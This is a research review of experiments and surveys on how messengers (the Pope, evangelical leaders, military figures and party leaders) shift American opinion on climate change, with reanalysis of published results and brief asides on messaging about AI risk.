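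Religious arguments had small effects too. Sarkar and Coppock include an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in which 1,720 people, nearly all of them Christians, read either nothing or a Christian's appeal to care for God's creation. The appeal raised the priority they gave to protecting the environment by 1.7 points. It also mentioned that many other Christians were taking action, so part of the gain may have come from showing readers that acting was acceptable for Christians. In another experiment, Bible verses about looking after the Earth raised support for climate policies by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. Both results are consistent with the Hayhoe lectures, which were nearly as effective without the Christian framework.

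### Pope Francis's encyclical

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical (an official letter on church teaching) that called preventing the harms of climate change a moral imperative. American Catholics could hardly have a more authoritative in-group messenger. They were also divided by party. Before the encyclical, 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that humans were causing climate change, according to Pew figures that Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) cite in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*

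Conservative Catholics therefore had to choose between their church's leader and their political allies. Li and colleagues studied this choice through 2,755 telephone interviews, half in the week before the encyclical came out and half two weeks after. They compared people who had heard of the encyclical with people who had not. They measured attitudes to climate change by combining answers to three questions: whether humans are causing it, how serious it is, and whether most scientists believe it is happening.

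Having heard of the encyclical was associated with more concern about climate change among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also considered the Pope less credible on climate change than those who did not. Li and colleagues interpret this as a way to avoid choosing between church and party, since a Catholic can decide that the Pope lacks expertise on this one subject and remain loyal to both.

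Prominent Catholic Republicans had already shown how to do this. Jeb Bush, then a presidential candidate, said that he didn't get economic policy from his pope, and former senator Rick Santorum said that the church would do better to leave science to scientists. Both men limited the Pope's authority to faith and morals. But Li and colleagues asked about the Pope's credibility on the "moral obligations to address climate change", so conservative Catholics who accepted that limit should still have trusted him. Their lower ratings suggest that they doubted his moral authority on climate change, and not only his grasp of science or economics.

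Comparing people who had heard of the encyclical with people who had not provides weak evidence of its effects. Only 29% of those interviewed after its release had heard of it, and they probably followed the news more closely than the rest. People who follow politics tend to hold more partisan views anyway, as Zhou's experiment with Republicans illustrates. Li and colleagues adjusted for education and for use of liberal and conservative media, which helps but cannot make the groups equivalent.

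Where people heard about the encyclical also matters. In a July 2015 survey that Li and colleagues cite, 40% of American Catholics were aware of it, and 23% of those, or about 9% of all American Catholics, had heard about it at Mass. Some conservatives must have first heard of it from commentators attacking it. Their lower concern may be a reaction to those attacks as much as to the Pope.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical did not rally broad support for climate change* quotes the study's suggestion that conservative Catholics' political identities and group norms outweighed their deference to religious authority. That is a strong conclusion for this kind of comparison. A second study from the same centre, *Processing the papal encyclical through perceptual filters* (Landrum, Lull and colleagues, 2017), had the advantage of a panel surveyed before and after the encyclical.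 It concluded that people accepted or rejected the Pope's message according to how credible they thought he was. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) reports that liberal ideology raised his credibility and conservative ideology lowered it.

Another analysis of panel data is more encouraging. *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?* (Schonfeld and Winter-Levy, 2020) found that the encyclical changed both factual beliefs and moral judgements. According to America magazine (2020), churchgoing Catholics became more likely to believe that climate change is real and caused by humans, and that there is a moral duty to act. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies. Churchgoers include liberals and moderates, whose movement could outweigh a reaction among conservatives, and churchgoers were the most likely to hear about the encyclical from a priest instead of a radio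 host. But the Pope also visited the United States that year, so the encyclical alone may not explain a change between two surveys.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who hears from the Pope. *Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division, and the Impact of Pope Francis* (Buckley, 2020) reports a late 2015 experiment that gave a national sample of Catholic voters either Francis's environmental message or a similar one from unnamed environmental leaders. The Pope's message affected conservative and highly religious Catholics, but no differently from other Catholics. Its effect differed sharply depending on whether people already approved of his leadership.

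This is the most informative of the papal studies about the effect of the messenger. It suggests that formal membership of a group matters less than what listeners think of the particular member. All of Buckley's participants were Catholic, like the Pope, yet their responses to him varied widely. Because the sample included no non-Catholics, the experiment can't measure whether sharing a religion with his listeners gave the Pope an advantage. It also took place months after the encyclical, when many participants would have known what the Pope thought and what his critics thought of him.

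Two further studies show that a messenger's apparent effect can depend on which outcome researchers measure. Buckley cites a 2017 paper by Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues whose title states its finding, *Brief Exposure to Pope Francis Heightens Moral Beliefs about Climate Change*. But a stronger belief that climate change is a moral issue need not lead to support for a costly policy. In an Italian experiment, *Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax*, linking the Pope to a tax on meat had no significant effect on Catholics' support for it. Highly religious people supported the tax slightly less after reading the papal message than after the control text, though the evidence for this difference is borderline. A meat tax is also hard to win support for in any case.

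The Pope may have done more to mobilise people who already agreed with him than to persuade others. *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* (2017), by Myers and colleagues, links his message to certain kinds of activism among Americans who were already convinced about climate change. Campaigners might well value this activism, but it is not their aim when they recruit a messenger to win over sceptics.

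### When religious leaders disagree

Unlike Catholics, American evangelicals have no central authority, so rival leaders can each claim to speak for them. Since the 1990s a small movement called Creation Care has tried to interest evangelicals in the environment. Its most prominent effort on global warming, the Evangelical Climate Initiative of 2006, drew organised opposition from other evangelicals.

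New America's *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* treats the evangelical climate campaign as a failure. It says the campaigners could bring people together but never became able to mobilise them, and that they faced opponents on the right who were working to hold a political coalition together. By 2012 even Jim Ball, a former head of the Evangelical Environmental Network, was calling attempts to win over right-wing evangelicals a "fool's errand", according to an account that Beisner cites.

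The Cornwall Alliance became the campaigners' best-known opponent. Theologians, church leaders and some scientists signed its *Evangelical Declaration on Global Warming* in 2009. Beisner says the group accepts that humans contribute to warming but sees no convincing evidence that the warming is dangerous, and thinks the cost of cutting emissions could exceed the benefit. Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb acknowledge that evangelical groups concerned about the climate have apparently had less impact than opponents such as Cornwall. They call for a new, broad evangelical alliance to speak "with one voice".

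Such an alliance would need more than impressive members. When evangelical leaders disagree, listeners need some other reason to choose which of them to follow. For many, that reason will be politics. Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb themselves mention research suggesting that political ideology leads some evangelicals to reject climate science, and that they then use theology to justify the rejection.

Disagreement among leaders should matter less if speakers persuade by giving permission, since a few respected evangelicals may be enough to give it. But a public dispute also shows how unwelcome the view is to others in the church, so it may lead people to change their minds but not to speak up. The same could happen with religious leaders who warn about AI, if others in their churches contradict them.

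An experiment could test this by showing evangelicals an appeal from Cizik, either alone or followed by a reply from Beisner. In the Hayhoe lectures and in Djupe and Gwiasda's experiment, the messenger had no opponent. The Pope had opponents by the time most Catholics heard his message, which may be one reason the studies of his encyclical found such divided reactions.

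## Military messengers

Pastors and politicians each speak for one part of the country, but the armed forces have admirers in both parties. *Do Source cues or frames matter* (Payne, Gainous and Merry, 2021) describes the military as the most trusted public institution in the United States, and *A call to arms for climate change* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021) adds that conservatives are especially supportive of it. Officers can also talk about damage to their own bases. In March 2019, for example, a flood covered part of the only runway at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska.

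The security argument doesn't always work without military messengers. In a 2012 experiment by Myers and colleagues, reading about climate change as a security threat angered people who doubted or dismissed climate change. The researchers suspected that the claim had come from the wrong messenger. If so, the same argument should work better when a general makes it.

### The same appeal from five sources

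*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) tested this with 1,850 people recruited through Mechanical Turk in July 2018. Everyone read a short appeal for energy efficiency and renewable energy. One version warned of migration and of conflicts over land and water that could end in war. The other warned of coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires. Each reader saw the argument credited to one of five sources, which were military leaders, Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, climate scientists or "some groups". About 185 people read each of the ten combinations, and this factorial design means the effect of the speaker can be separated from the effect of the warning.

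Military leaders had their clearest effect on a question that asked people to rate the threat climate change poses to national security from 1 to 5. The table shows how much each source changed the answers, compared with the same message from "some groups". The 95% margins of error come from the published standard errors.

| Source and message | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Military leaders, security | +0.47 (± 0.45) | +0.28 (± 0.35) |
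| Military leaders, environment | +0.13 (± 0.51) | +0.57 (± 0.37) |
| Republican leaders, security | +0.22 (± 0.45) | −0.15 (± 0.35) |
| Republican leaders, environment | +0.18 (± 0.51) | +0.21 (± 0.39) |
| Democratic leaders, security | +0.19 (± 0.43) | −0.21 (± 0.37) |
| Democratic leaders, environment | −0.21 (± 0.49) | +0.19 (± 0.39) |
| Climate scientists, security | +0.12 (± 0.41) | +0.19 (± 0.37) |
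| Climate scientists, environment | +0.09 (± 0.49) | +0.06 (± 0.39) |

Military leaders raised the perceived threat by 0.30 points among Republicans and 0.43 among Democrats, averaged over the two messages. They had little other effect. When they delivered the security message, support for renewable energy laws rose by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale in the whole sample, and belief that climate change is happening fell by 0.13. Both changes are well within the margin of error.

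Republican leaders did more to change Republicans' minds about the science. When they delivered the security message, Republicans' belief that political motives drive climate research fell by 0.96 points out of 7 (± 0.73). When they delivered the environmental message, Republicans' belief in a scientific consensus rose by 0.60 (± 0.61) and their support for the laws by 0.51 (± 0.71), while Democrats' answers to both questions hardly changed. The apparent shared-identity advantage is about 0.6 points, with a margin of error larger than that. Democrats also had little room to rise, since they already averaged more than 6 out of 7 on both questions.

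Some combinations may have done harm. Republicans who read the environmental message from Democratic leaders were more likely to call human-caused climate change a hoax, by 0.60 points (± 0.71), and to suspect political motives, by 0.59. With the security message, however, their suspicion of political motives fell by 0.50. (In a summary for The Conversation, Bolsen and colleagues report that it rose, but their own table shows the fall.)

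The oddest result was that crediting climate scientists with the security message lowered belief that climate change is happening by 0.41 points in the whole sample, and support for the laws by 0.31. Bolsen and colleagues treat this as a warning to scientists who speak about policy. But the published standard errors imply that the group given this message happened to contain roughly a quarter more Republicans than the comparison group, which would lower its average whatever the message did. Within each party the fall in belief was smaller, 0.32 points among Republicans and 0.17 among Democrats, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The scientists' environmental message had no detectable effect on the whole sample.

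All of these results call for further caution, because the study made many comparisons and used a lenient test. Bolsen and colleagues mark a result as significant if it passes a one-sided test at the 10% level in either direction, so about one comparison in five would pass by chance. Their two tables of results by party contain 112 comparisons, with 24 of them marked significant, and chance alone would produce about 22. By the usual two-sided 5% standard, only three or four would pass, fewer than the five or six expected by chance. The military's effect on the perceived security threat is more believable than the rest, because the researchers predicted it for the security message and it also appeared with the environmental one.

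### A soldier against a scientist

Bolsen's military leaders were generals and other senior officials. Motta and colleagues wondered whether an ordinary soldier could also be an effective messenger, partly because the public might suspect a general of political ambition. In May 2019 they showed 1,702 American adults a short, invented opinion article. Its author was either a soldier with ten years in the Army, writing in *The Military Times*, or a climate scientist, writing in *Scientific American*. Each author made either a security argument or an environmental one. A fifth group read about the history of baseball.

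In the main result, the predicted share of the most conservative people who believed that humans are causing climate change was 16% with the baseball article and 38% with the soldier's security article. The share who considered climate change very or extremely dangerous rose from 19% to 31%, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker. The effect was smaller toward the middle of the ideological scale, where the coefficients imply a rise in belief of about 8 percentage points.

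This comparison can't show whether the soldier mattered, since the baseball article had neither a soldier nor an argument about climate. The design can show it, because the scientist made the security argument too. The next table works out the missing comparisons from the paper's published coefficients. (Rounding makes one figure a point higher than the paper's own.)

| Article read by the strongest conservatives | Humans cause climate change | It is very or extremely dangerous |
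|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 16% | 20% |
| Scientist, environment | 32% | 23% |
| Soldier, environment | 31% | 19% |
| Scientist, security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier, security | 38% | 31% |

The soldier and the scientist did about equally well on human causation. A conventional article by a scientist accounts for 16 of the 22 points, having the scientist make the security argument instead adds about 5, and replacing the scientist with a soldier adds the last one. On danger, the soldier was 4 points ahead of the scientist when both made the security argument and 4 points behind when both made the environmental one. These gaps are well within the margin of error, though they would make sense if people listen to soldiers about security and to scientists about nature. The experiment is decent evidence that reading about climate change moved conservatives, weak evidence that security was the better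 argument, and no real evidence that conservatives prefer to hear it from a soldier.

The author and the publication also changed together, so an effect of the magazine could hide a small effect of the soldier. None of the articles changed conservatives' support for climate policies, but Motta and colleagues point out that the articles didn't recommend any. Bolsen's appeals did recommend policies, and military leaders made little difference to support for those either.

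Motta's team argues that a soldier worried about climate change is a realistic messenger, citing a separate survey of 293 service members and veterans that they describe in The Conversation. In that survey, 44% thought humans were the main cause of warming, slightly below the 48% of all Americans in a 2016 Pew survey. Among those who said the Earth is warming, 77% expected storms or floods to damage coastal bases and 61% expected droughts and famine to cause military conflict. The researchers put these two questions only to that group, which the published breakdown implies was a little under four-fifths of the sample, so the shares of the whole sample were about 60% and just under half. A campaign could find plenty of sincere soldiers, especially to talk about flooded bases, but it would be wrong to present them as speaking for the armed forces as a whole.

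### Less favourable tests

Payne and colleagues varied both the source of a climate message and its argument. Crediting the message to the military generally weakened the belief that humans are causing climate change, among Republicans and Democrats alike. Crediting it to the Environmental Protection Agency worked better. The researchers conclude that security framing has limits and that neutral, non-partisan sources matter, especially for Republicans.

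Security arguments also differ in their effects. Gainous and Merry's *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* compared three and found that the argument about energy dependence had the strongest effects, which were positive among Republicans and negative among Democrats. A general who makes that argument could lose Democrats' support even if they respect him.

In an undergraduate honours thesis, *The Conservative Case for Climate Change Belief*, Brown (2020) recruited 414 people who had denied that human activity is changing the climate. Some read a security message from a soldier, and others read the same words from a professor of national security studies. On a scale from 0 to 10, concern averaged 4.2 after the soldier's message and 4.0 after the professor's, and belief in human causation averaged 4.0 after both. With about 60 people in each group, only a difference of more than a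 point would have been clear.

Brown also paired a border patrol agent with a professor of migration, and a high school science teacher with a climatologist. Across the three topics, the people with practical jobs raised more concern than the academics, but the soldier was the least effective of them. Brown attributes this to the security message, which left readers to work out how a threat to military bases could affect their own safety. The teacher earned the highest ratings for trustworthiness, knowledge, sincerity and likability, while participants rated the border patrol agent as most similar to themselves.

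### Fellow member, expert or national symbol

Only about one American in ten has served in the armed forces, according to Motta and colleagues, so most conservatives don't share a group with an officer as they do with a Republican senator. But people can identify with a group they have never joined, as football supporters do with their team. Brown's border patrol agent suggests that sceptics may feel this way about some uniformed jobs.

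If conservatives treat officers as their own, military messengers should gain more among Republicans than among Democrats on every kind of climate question. Bolsen's results don't show this. The gain on perceived security threat was 0.12 points smaller among Republicans, with a margin of error of about 0.43, so a modestly larger gain among Republicans is possible, but there is no sign of one. Motta's soldier did no better than a scientist among the strongest conservatives and about 3 points worse among the strongest liberals. This hints at a difference between the two sides, but over 90% of those liberals accepted human causation without reading anything about it, and the gap could easily be chance.

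Better support for the idea comes from outside climate research. Motta and colleagues cite work by Golby, Feaver and Dropp, who found that Republicans in particular follow senior officers' views on the use of military force. But those officers were speaking about their own profession.

People may instead listen to officers because officers know about security. In that case, Democrats should respond as much as Republicans, mostly on questions about security, and a general should be more persuasive than a private. This fits Bolsen's main result, in which Democrats moved at least as much as Republicans on the security question and neither party moved much on the others. It would also explain why Payne's team got better results with the Environmental Protection Agency than with the military, since they asked about the cause of climate change, which isn't a military matter.

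Democrats responded more when military leaders delivered the environmental message than when they delivered the security one, although an expert in security should add most to the security message. Perhaps readers who learned that generals were worried about droughts and wildfires concluded that these must be a security problem, even if the text never said so. People who had just read about war over water would already have made that connection. Democrats could draw the conclusion as easily as Republicans, since it doesn't depend on any special fondness for generals.

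Military messengers may instead be persuasive because the uniform stands for the country. Democrats should then respond about as well as Republicans, but the same is true if expertise is the reason, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart by comparing the parties alone. A national symbol, however, should be persuasive about coral reefs as well as naval bases, and an ordinary soldier should do about as well as a general. Bolsen found only a narrow effect, and the soldier in Motta's study was not especially persuasive. Both results count against this explanation, as does the fall in belief in both parties that Payne and colleagues found.

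Expertise is the best explanation so far, though the evidence for it comes largely from one question in one experiment. A better test would add a speaker whom Americans admire but who knows nothing about defence, such as an Olympic champion. It would also compare veterans with people who have never served. That would require recruiting extra veterans, because a sample the size of Motta's would normally include only about 170 people with military experience, or 34 for each article.

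If generals' influence comes from expertise, their warnings about AI in weapons might persuade both parties, but they might have less to add on whether humans could lose control of AI altogether.

### Letters from senior officers

Officers have also made public appeals outside experiments. Stephen Cheney, a retired brigadier general, argued in *The Hill* in 2018 that climate security is national security. In 2019, more than four dozen senior military figures opposed a Trump administration plan for a panel to challenge the government's warnings about climate change, according to *The Conversation*. Veterans may find it easier to make such appeals than serving soldiers, who answer to a chain of command.

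Neither appeal comes with a measurement of its effect on public opinion. Motta and colleagues leave open whether a widely shared article by a service member, or a Pentagon report, can change conservatives' views in ordinary life. They expect smaller effects than in their experiment, because people forget what they read and hear Republican politicians play down the threat.

The influence on policy is also hard to trace. The 2018 defence authorisation act required the Pentagon to name the ten bases most at risk from climate change, and the Pentagon reported that more than half of its most important installations were vulnerable. Congress evidently wanted the military's assessment, but that doesn't show that officers' appeals persuaded anyone to ask for it.

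Polls taken before and after a letter from retired officers would be unlikely to detect its effect. Most Americans hadn't heard of the Pope's encyclical soon after its release, and the letter would surely reach fewer people. If 5% of the public heard about it and their concern rose by 10 points, the national figure would rise by half a point, less than an ordinary poll's margin of error.

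## Cues from party leaders, and reactions against the other party

Most Americans already know which party worries about climate change before a general or a pastor talks to them about it. This was not always the case. In 1990, Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican in the House, co-sponsored the bill that expanded the Clean Air Act. He later attacked climate science, and Benegal and Scruggs used that attack in their experiment. In February 2015, as a senator, he tossed a snowball on the Senate floor to mock the idea that the world was warming.

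### How the parties divided

Guber (2017) recounts in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* that environmental protection began as a cause for both parties. The Senate passed the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act with no votes against, and the House passed the 1990 amendments by 401 to 25. But this support was broad rather than strong. Few politicians wanted to oppose cleaner air while the public was paying attention, but a study of House votes had found Democrats more favourable to environmental laws as early as the mid-1970s.

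Climate change became linked to the Democratic Party early on. Environmentalists and climate scientists formed alliances with Democratic politicians in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Some Democrats were open about having other goals. Senator Timothy Wirth of Colorado wanted to "try to ride the global warming issue" because saving energy would be the right policy even if the theory turned out to be wrong. Republicans who heard this had some reason to suspect that Democrats were using the science to promote a policy they already wanted.

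Still, a belief in small government didn't have to lead to opposition to environmentalism. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* points out that Republicans turned against environmentalism only after 1990, about a decade after Ronald Reagan took office, and that Britain's Conservatives never did, although Margaret Thatcher held views about the state similar to Reagan's.

The parties split over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on greenhouse gas emissions. American conservatives attacked both its cost and the science behind it. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress on their votes, and by 2013 the average scores for Democrats and Republicans were more than 70 points apart.

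Ordinary Republicans and Democrats held similar beliefs about climate change until the Kyoto debate, according to *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula. In Gallup polls they cite, the partisan gap in the share of people who worried a great deal about the climate grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

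Politicians therefore seem to have divided before voters did. The gap between voters can widen without Republicans becoming less concerned. *Climate Change in the American Mind* cites a Pew survey in which the share of Democrats who called climate change a top priority for the government rose by 27 points between 2010 and 2018, while the share of Republicans rose by 7. The gap on that measure grew by 20 points even though both parties moved in the same direction. A full explanation has to cover Democrats' growing concern as well as Republicans' doubts.

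### How a leader's position reaches the public

Few people have the time to judge climate science for themselves, so many rely on politicians they trust. Voters begin to divide when party leaders take opposing positions and journalists report them. The share of climate coverage that mentioned politicians rose from about a quarter around the time of Kyoto to more than half in 2014, according to the essay for the Breakthrough Institute. People who follow politics learn their party's position first, and many adopt it, while those who ignore politics may learn it much later or not at all. If this account is right, the gap between the parties' voters should be widest among those who follow politics most closely.

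Polls fit that prediction. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup surveys from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party was an increasingly important predictor of environmental concern. People seemed to sort themselves by party only as they gained information and learned what leaders thought. Graphs by the political scientist Michael Tesler in The Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure* (2011) show that better-educated liberals and conservatives are further apart on global warming than less educated ones.

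Another possible explanation for this pattern is that attentive conservatives understand better than other conservatives that global warming would justify more regulation, and doubt the science for that reason, whatever their leaders say. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tried to separate the two explanations.

He first compared climate change with evolution, which many conservatives also doubt but party leaders seldom argue about. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, yet it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If attentive conservatives were just more hostile to science in general, they should have doubted both more than other conservatives did. The comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that conservatives who already doubted climate change sought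 out news that agreed with them.

Tesler also found that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were *more* likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about global warming. The science had much the same implications for regulation then, so it is hard to argue that informed conservatives doubt it because of those implications. Some of the change may have come from people ceasing to call themselves conservatives, but many people would have had to do so to reverse the pattern.

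His evidence from other countries also suggests that party leaders influence opinion on climate change. The United States was the only nation in which interest in politics predicted both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. Guber describes the Republican Party as unusual among conservative parties in rejecting climate science, so a politically interested conservative elsewhere would have heard a different message. But the United States also differs from other rich countries in its media and energy industry, and a comparison between nations can't separate these influences from the effect of party leaders.

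Tesler also ran a national survey experiment, which suggested that Americans would be less sceptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, whereas a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about evolution. This is his most useful result for a campaign, because it concerns something Republican politicians could do. But the condition is hard to meet, since it requires many Republicans in Congress rather than one dissenter like Bob Inglis.

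### Why Republicans heard so much from Democrats

For years the news contained few statements about the climate from Republican leaders, so Republican voters probably didn't learn their scepticism from them. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, propose that these voters were reacting against Democrats instead. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism, with annual figures from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly ones from 2001, and used software to track what the news reported about each party's position. Republicans' scepticism moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones, and the cues seemed to come first.

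News coverage makes this plausible. At various points Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of all stories about climate change, while the share featuring Republicans declined after 2001 and eventually fell below 10%. At least 90% of Democrats' messages since the 1990s supported climate science or climate policy, but Republicans' messages were mixed. Under George W. Bush, fewer than a fifth of Republicans' statements cast doubt on the science, and even in Barack Obama's second term only a little over 40% opposed either the science or policies to limit warming. A Republican who followed the news would have found it much easier to learn Democrats' position than their own party's.

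Al Gore, the former vice president, is the obvious example. He released his documentary, *An Inconvenient Truth*, in 2006, when three-quarters of Republicans viewed him unfavourably. The following year he featured in nearly a quarter of network television broadcasts about climate change, almost a fifth of newspaper stories about it and more than half of those on Fox News.

The better-known explanation for Republican doubt is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks campaigned for years to mislead the public. Merkley and Stecula reply that the public saw little of this campaign. By their count, people and groups who denied the science never appeared in more than a quarter of news articles on climate change between 1984 and 2014. Only 8% of articles gave doubts about the science as much weight as the consensus or rejected the consensus. But they accept that the campaign may have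 influenced Republican politicians, whose silence could then have left Democrats to define the issue. Both explanations would then be partly right.

The Fox News figure also raises a problem for their account. Fox was far more likely than other outlets to carry messages disputing the scientific consensus, so its viewers would often have heard Gore's opinions alongside a conservative's reply. A count of Democratic cues in the news would include such stories, even though the conservative's reply may be what changed viewers' minds. Trends over time also have many possible causes. In the years after Gore's film, the country went through a deep recession, elected a Democratic president and saw the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement.

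Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment with 3,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Republicans who learned that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science expressed more sceptical views. Random assignment rules out the recession and Fox News as explanations, so this is better evidence of a backlash against the other party than the trends are. But it conflicts somewhat with Benegal and Scruggs, who found that a correction from a Democratic senator worked slightly better than no correction.

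The experiment also can't show that Democratic leaders influence Republicans more than they influence Democrats, because few Democrats were left to persuade. In 2015, 89% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told Gallup that global warming would happen within their lifetimes. This ceiling effect can make a speaker seem only to repel his opponents, because supporters who already agree with him can't move much further in his direction.

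### When the same proposal comes from the other party

Climate policy is a better place to look for both kinds of influence, because more people are undecided about it. In 2012, Guisinger and Saunders asked 2,000 Americans nine questions about international issues for *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*. One was about cap and trade, a system that limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Some people read only a short description of the policy. Others read the same description and were also told that it was supported by "economists", "Republican economists" or "Democratic economists", with no other changes to the text.

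The table shows the number of opponents of cap and trade per supporter, calculated from the published coefficients. A lower figure means more support.

| Who endorsed cap and trade | Republicans: opponents per supporter | Democrats: opponents per supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.5 | 0.20 |
| Economists, no party given | 3.7 | 0.28 |
| Democratic economists | 3.6 | 0.22 |
| Republican economists | 1.8 | 0.57 |

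Compared with an endorsement from economists of no stated party, one from Republican economists halved the ratio of opponents to supporters among Republicans and doubled it among Democrats. This difference between the parties is one of the clearest shared-identity advantages in research on climate messengers, but about half of it, measured in odds, comes from putting Democrats off. Among Democrats, opposition rose from 11% with no endorsement to 27% with the Republican economists' endorsement, while support fell from 59% to 47%.

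An endorsement from Democratic economists left Republicans' views almost unchanged, although Merkley and Stecula's theory predicts a backlash. The margin of error is wide enough to hide a sizeable one, though, and Republicans may have learned nothing new from the endorsement. Cap and trade began as a Republican idea, but by 2012 its support among politicians came mainly from Democrats, and most people who cared would have known that. The same reasoning explains why the endorsement had no effect on Democrats, even though 30% of them had no opinion and could have moved.

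Democrats also don't seem to react badly to every Republican endorsement. In the same survey, Republican experts who opposed an air strike on Iran's nuclear programme made Republicans less keen on one without provoking a backlash among Democrats. In Benegal and Scruggs's experiment, Democrats responded well to a Republican who defended climate science, and so did independents who leaned toward neither party, according to The Monkey Cage. Perhaps Democrats welcome a Republican who confirms what they already believe, but wonder what is wrong with a particular policy when a Republican endorses it.

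### Dislike of opponents, or a guess about one's own side

Backlash could arise in two ways. Republicans may dislike Gore so much that they reject whatever he supports. Or they may guess from his support that Republican leaders are opposed, and follow those leaders. In the second case, they are acting out of loyalty to their own party, even though they seem to be reacting against Democrats.

Van Boven and Sherman give some reasons to believe that people's guesses about party opinion matter. People infer Republican opposition from Democratic support even when they know nothing about what Republicans think. In the experiments on perceived party opinion, people's estimates of their own party's views predicted their support for a policy better than their estimates of the other party's views did. In these estimates, people consistently exaggerated how strongly ordinary members of each party opposed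 the other's proposals.

Dislike of the other party probably contributes to the backlash too. Anger makes people's political views more polarised and makes the parties seem further apart, whereas sadness doesn't and may even bring them closer. If the backlash came only from people guessing where their own party stands, the emotional tone of a speech shouldn't matter much.

If Republicans are guessing that their own leaders disagree with the Democrats, a campaign could prevent the backlash by showing that some of those leaders agree. If they simply dislike the messenger, that information would help less, and the Democrat would do better to stay out of the campaign. An experiment could test this by telling all participants that Gore supports a policy, and telling only half of them that senior Republicans also support it.

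The nearest existing test comes from Australia. Supporters of the Greens and of the conservative parties moved closer together on an emissions trading plan when they learned that leaders of both Labor and the Liberals, the main conservative party, backed it. The same voters moved further apart on renewable energy targets when they learned that conservative leaders wanted to cut the targets. Joint support seems to have reduced the division, as the guessing explanation predicts, although conservatives may have responded to their own leaders' support and ignored Labor's.

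In 2016, Washington State voted on a carbon tax that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Van Boven, Sherman and Phillip Ehret could therefore truthfully tell some people that Democrats supported it and Republicans opposed it, and tell others the reverse. Democrats favoured the tax more than Republicans did in both cases, but the gap was larger when people read about Democratic support and Republican opposition.

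Most experiments on party cues invent a politician or a proposal, so an effect from real endorsements of a policy that people were about to vote on is reassuring. But each version mentioned both parties, so we can't tell whether a Republican who became less supportive was following the Republicans who opposed the tax or avoiding the Democrats who supported it. Separating the two would have required versions that mentioned only one party.

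The same research group also interviewed four former members of Congress. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) conclude from the interviews and a national experiment that politicians, like ordinary citizens, support policies from their own party. Four interviews can't establish how common this is in Congress. If it is common, convincing a Republican leader of the science won't be enough to recruit him, because he will also watch what other Republicans do.

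Reactions to the Green New Deal, a Democratic plan for climate and jobs, followed a similar pattern outside an experiment. At the end of 2018, supporters of both parties liked the plan's contents. Over the following months, prominent Democrats such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez promoted it, and Republican opposition grew, most of all among people who watched Fox News. Republicans may have been reacting to Ocasio-Cortez, to Fox's arguments against her plan, or to both. Whatever the cause, a new proposal can lose early support among one party's voters once it becomes associated with a famous politician from the other.

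### Limits on what leaders can do

Party cues are easier to notice in experiments than in ordinary news, because participants read a short text with few facts besides the party label. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that cues in real coverage barely changed most people's views on policy. Party cues could still have shaped opinion over the long run, since small effects could add up over decades of coverage, and many followers may have taken their party's side long ago. But the finding suggests that a news report about one Republican senator's support for climate action would change few minds.

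Party also matters less on questions that haven't become partisan. Guisinger and Saunders also asked about accusations that China was manipulating its currency, on which the experts favoured leaving American policy unchanged. About eight Republicans disagreed with that view for each one who shared it. After reading the experts' opinion, the ratio fell to about 2.0 if the experts had no stated party, 1.7 if they were Democrats and 1.5 if they were Republicans, so Republicans were willing to learn from Democrats on this question.

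The results were similar on the other questions where most people disagreed with the experts but the parties were not far apart. But on cap and trade, economists with no stated party did not clearly move either Republicans or Democrats. Neutral experts seem most useful early in a debate, before people know which answer their side supports. This claim about timing is an inference, because Guisinger and Saunders compared different issues at one moment and did not follow a single issue as it became partisan.

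A political dispute can also weaken an expert message among supporters of both parties. *Do Partisanship and Politicization Undermine the Impact of Scientific Consensus* (Bolsen and Druckman), which studied 1,329 people in July 2014, found that politicisation reduced the effect of a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change for nearly all partisans, including Democrats. But a speaker accused of partisan bias can still persuade people. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that telling people ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less effective at changing their minds about economic policy.

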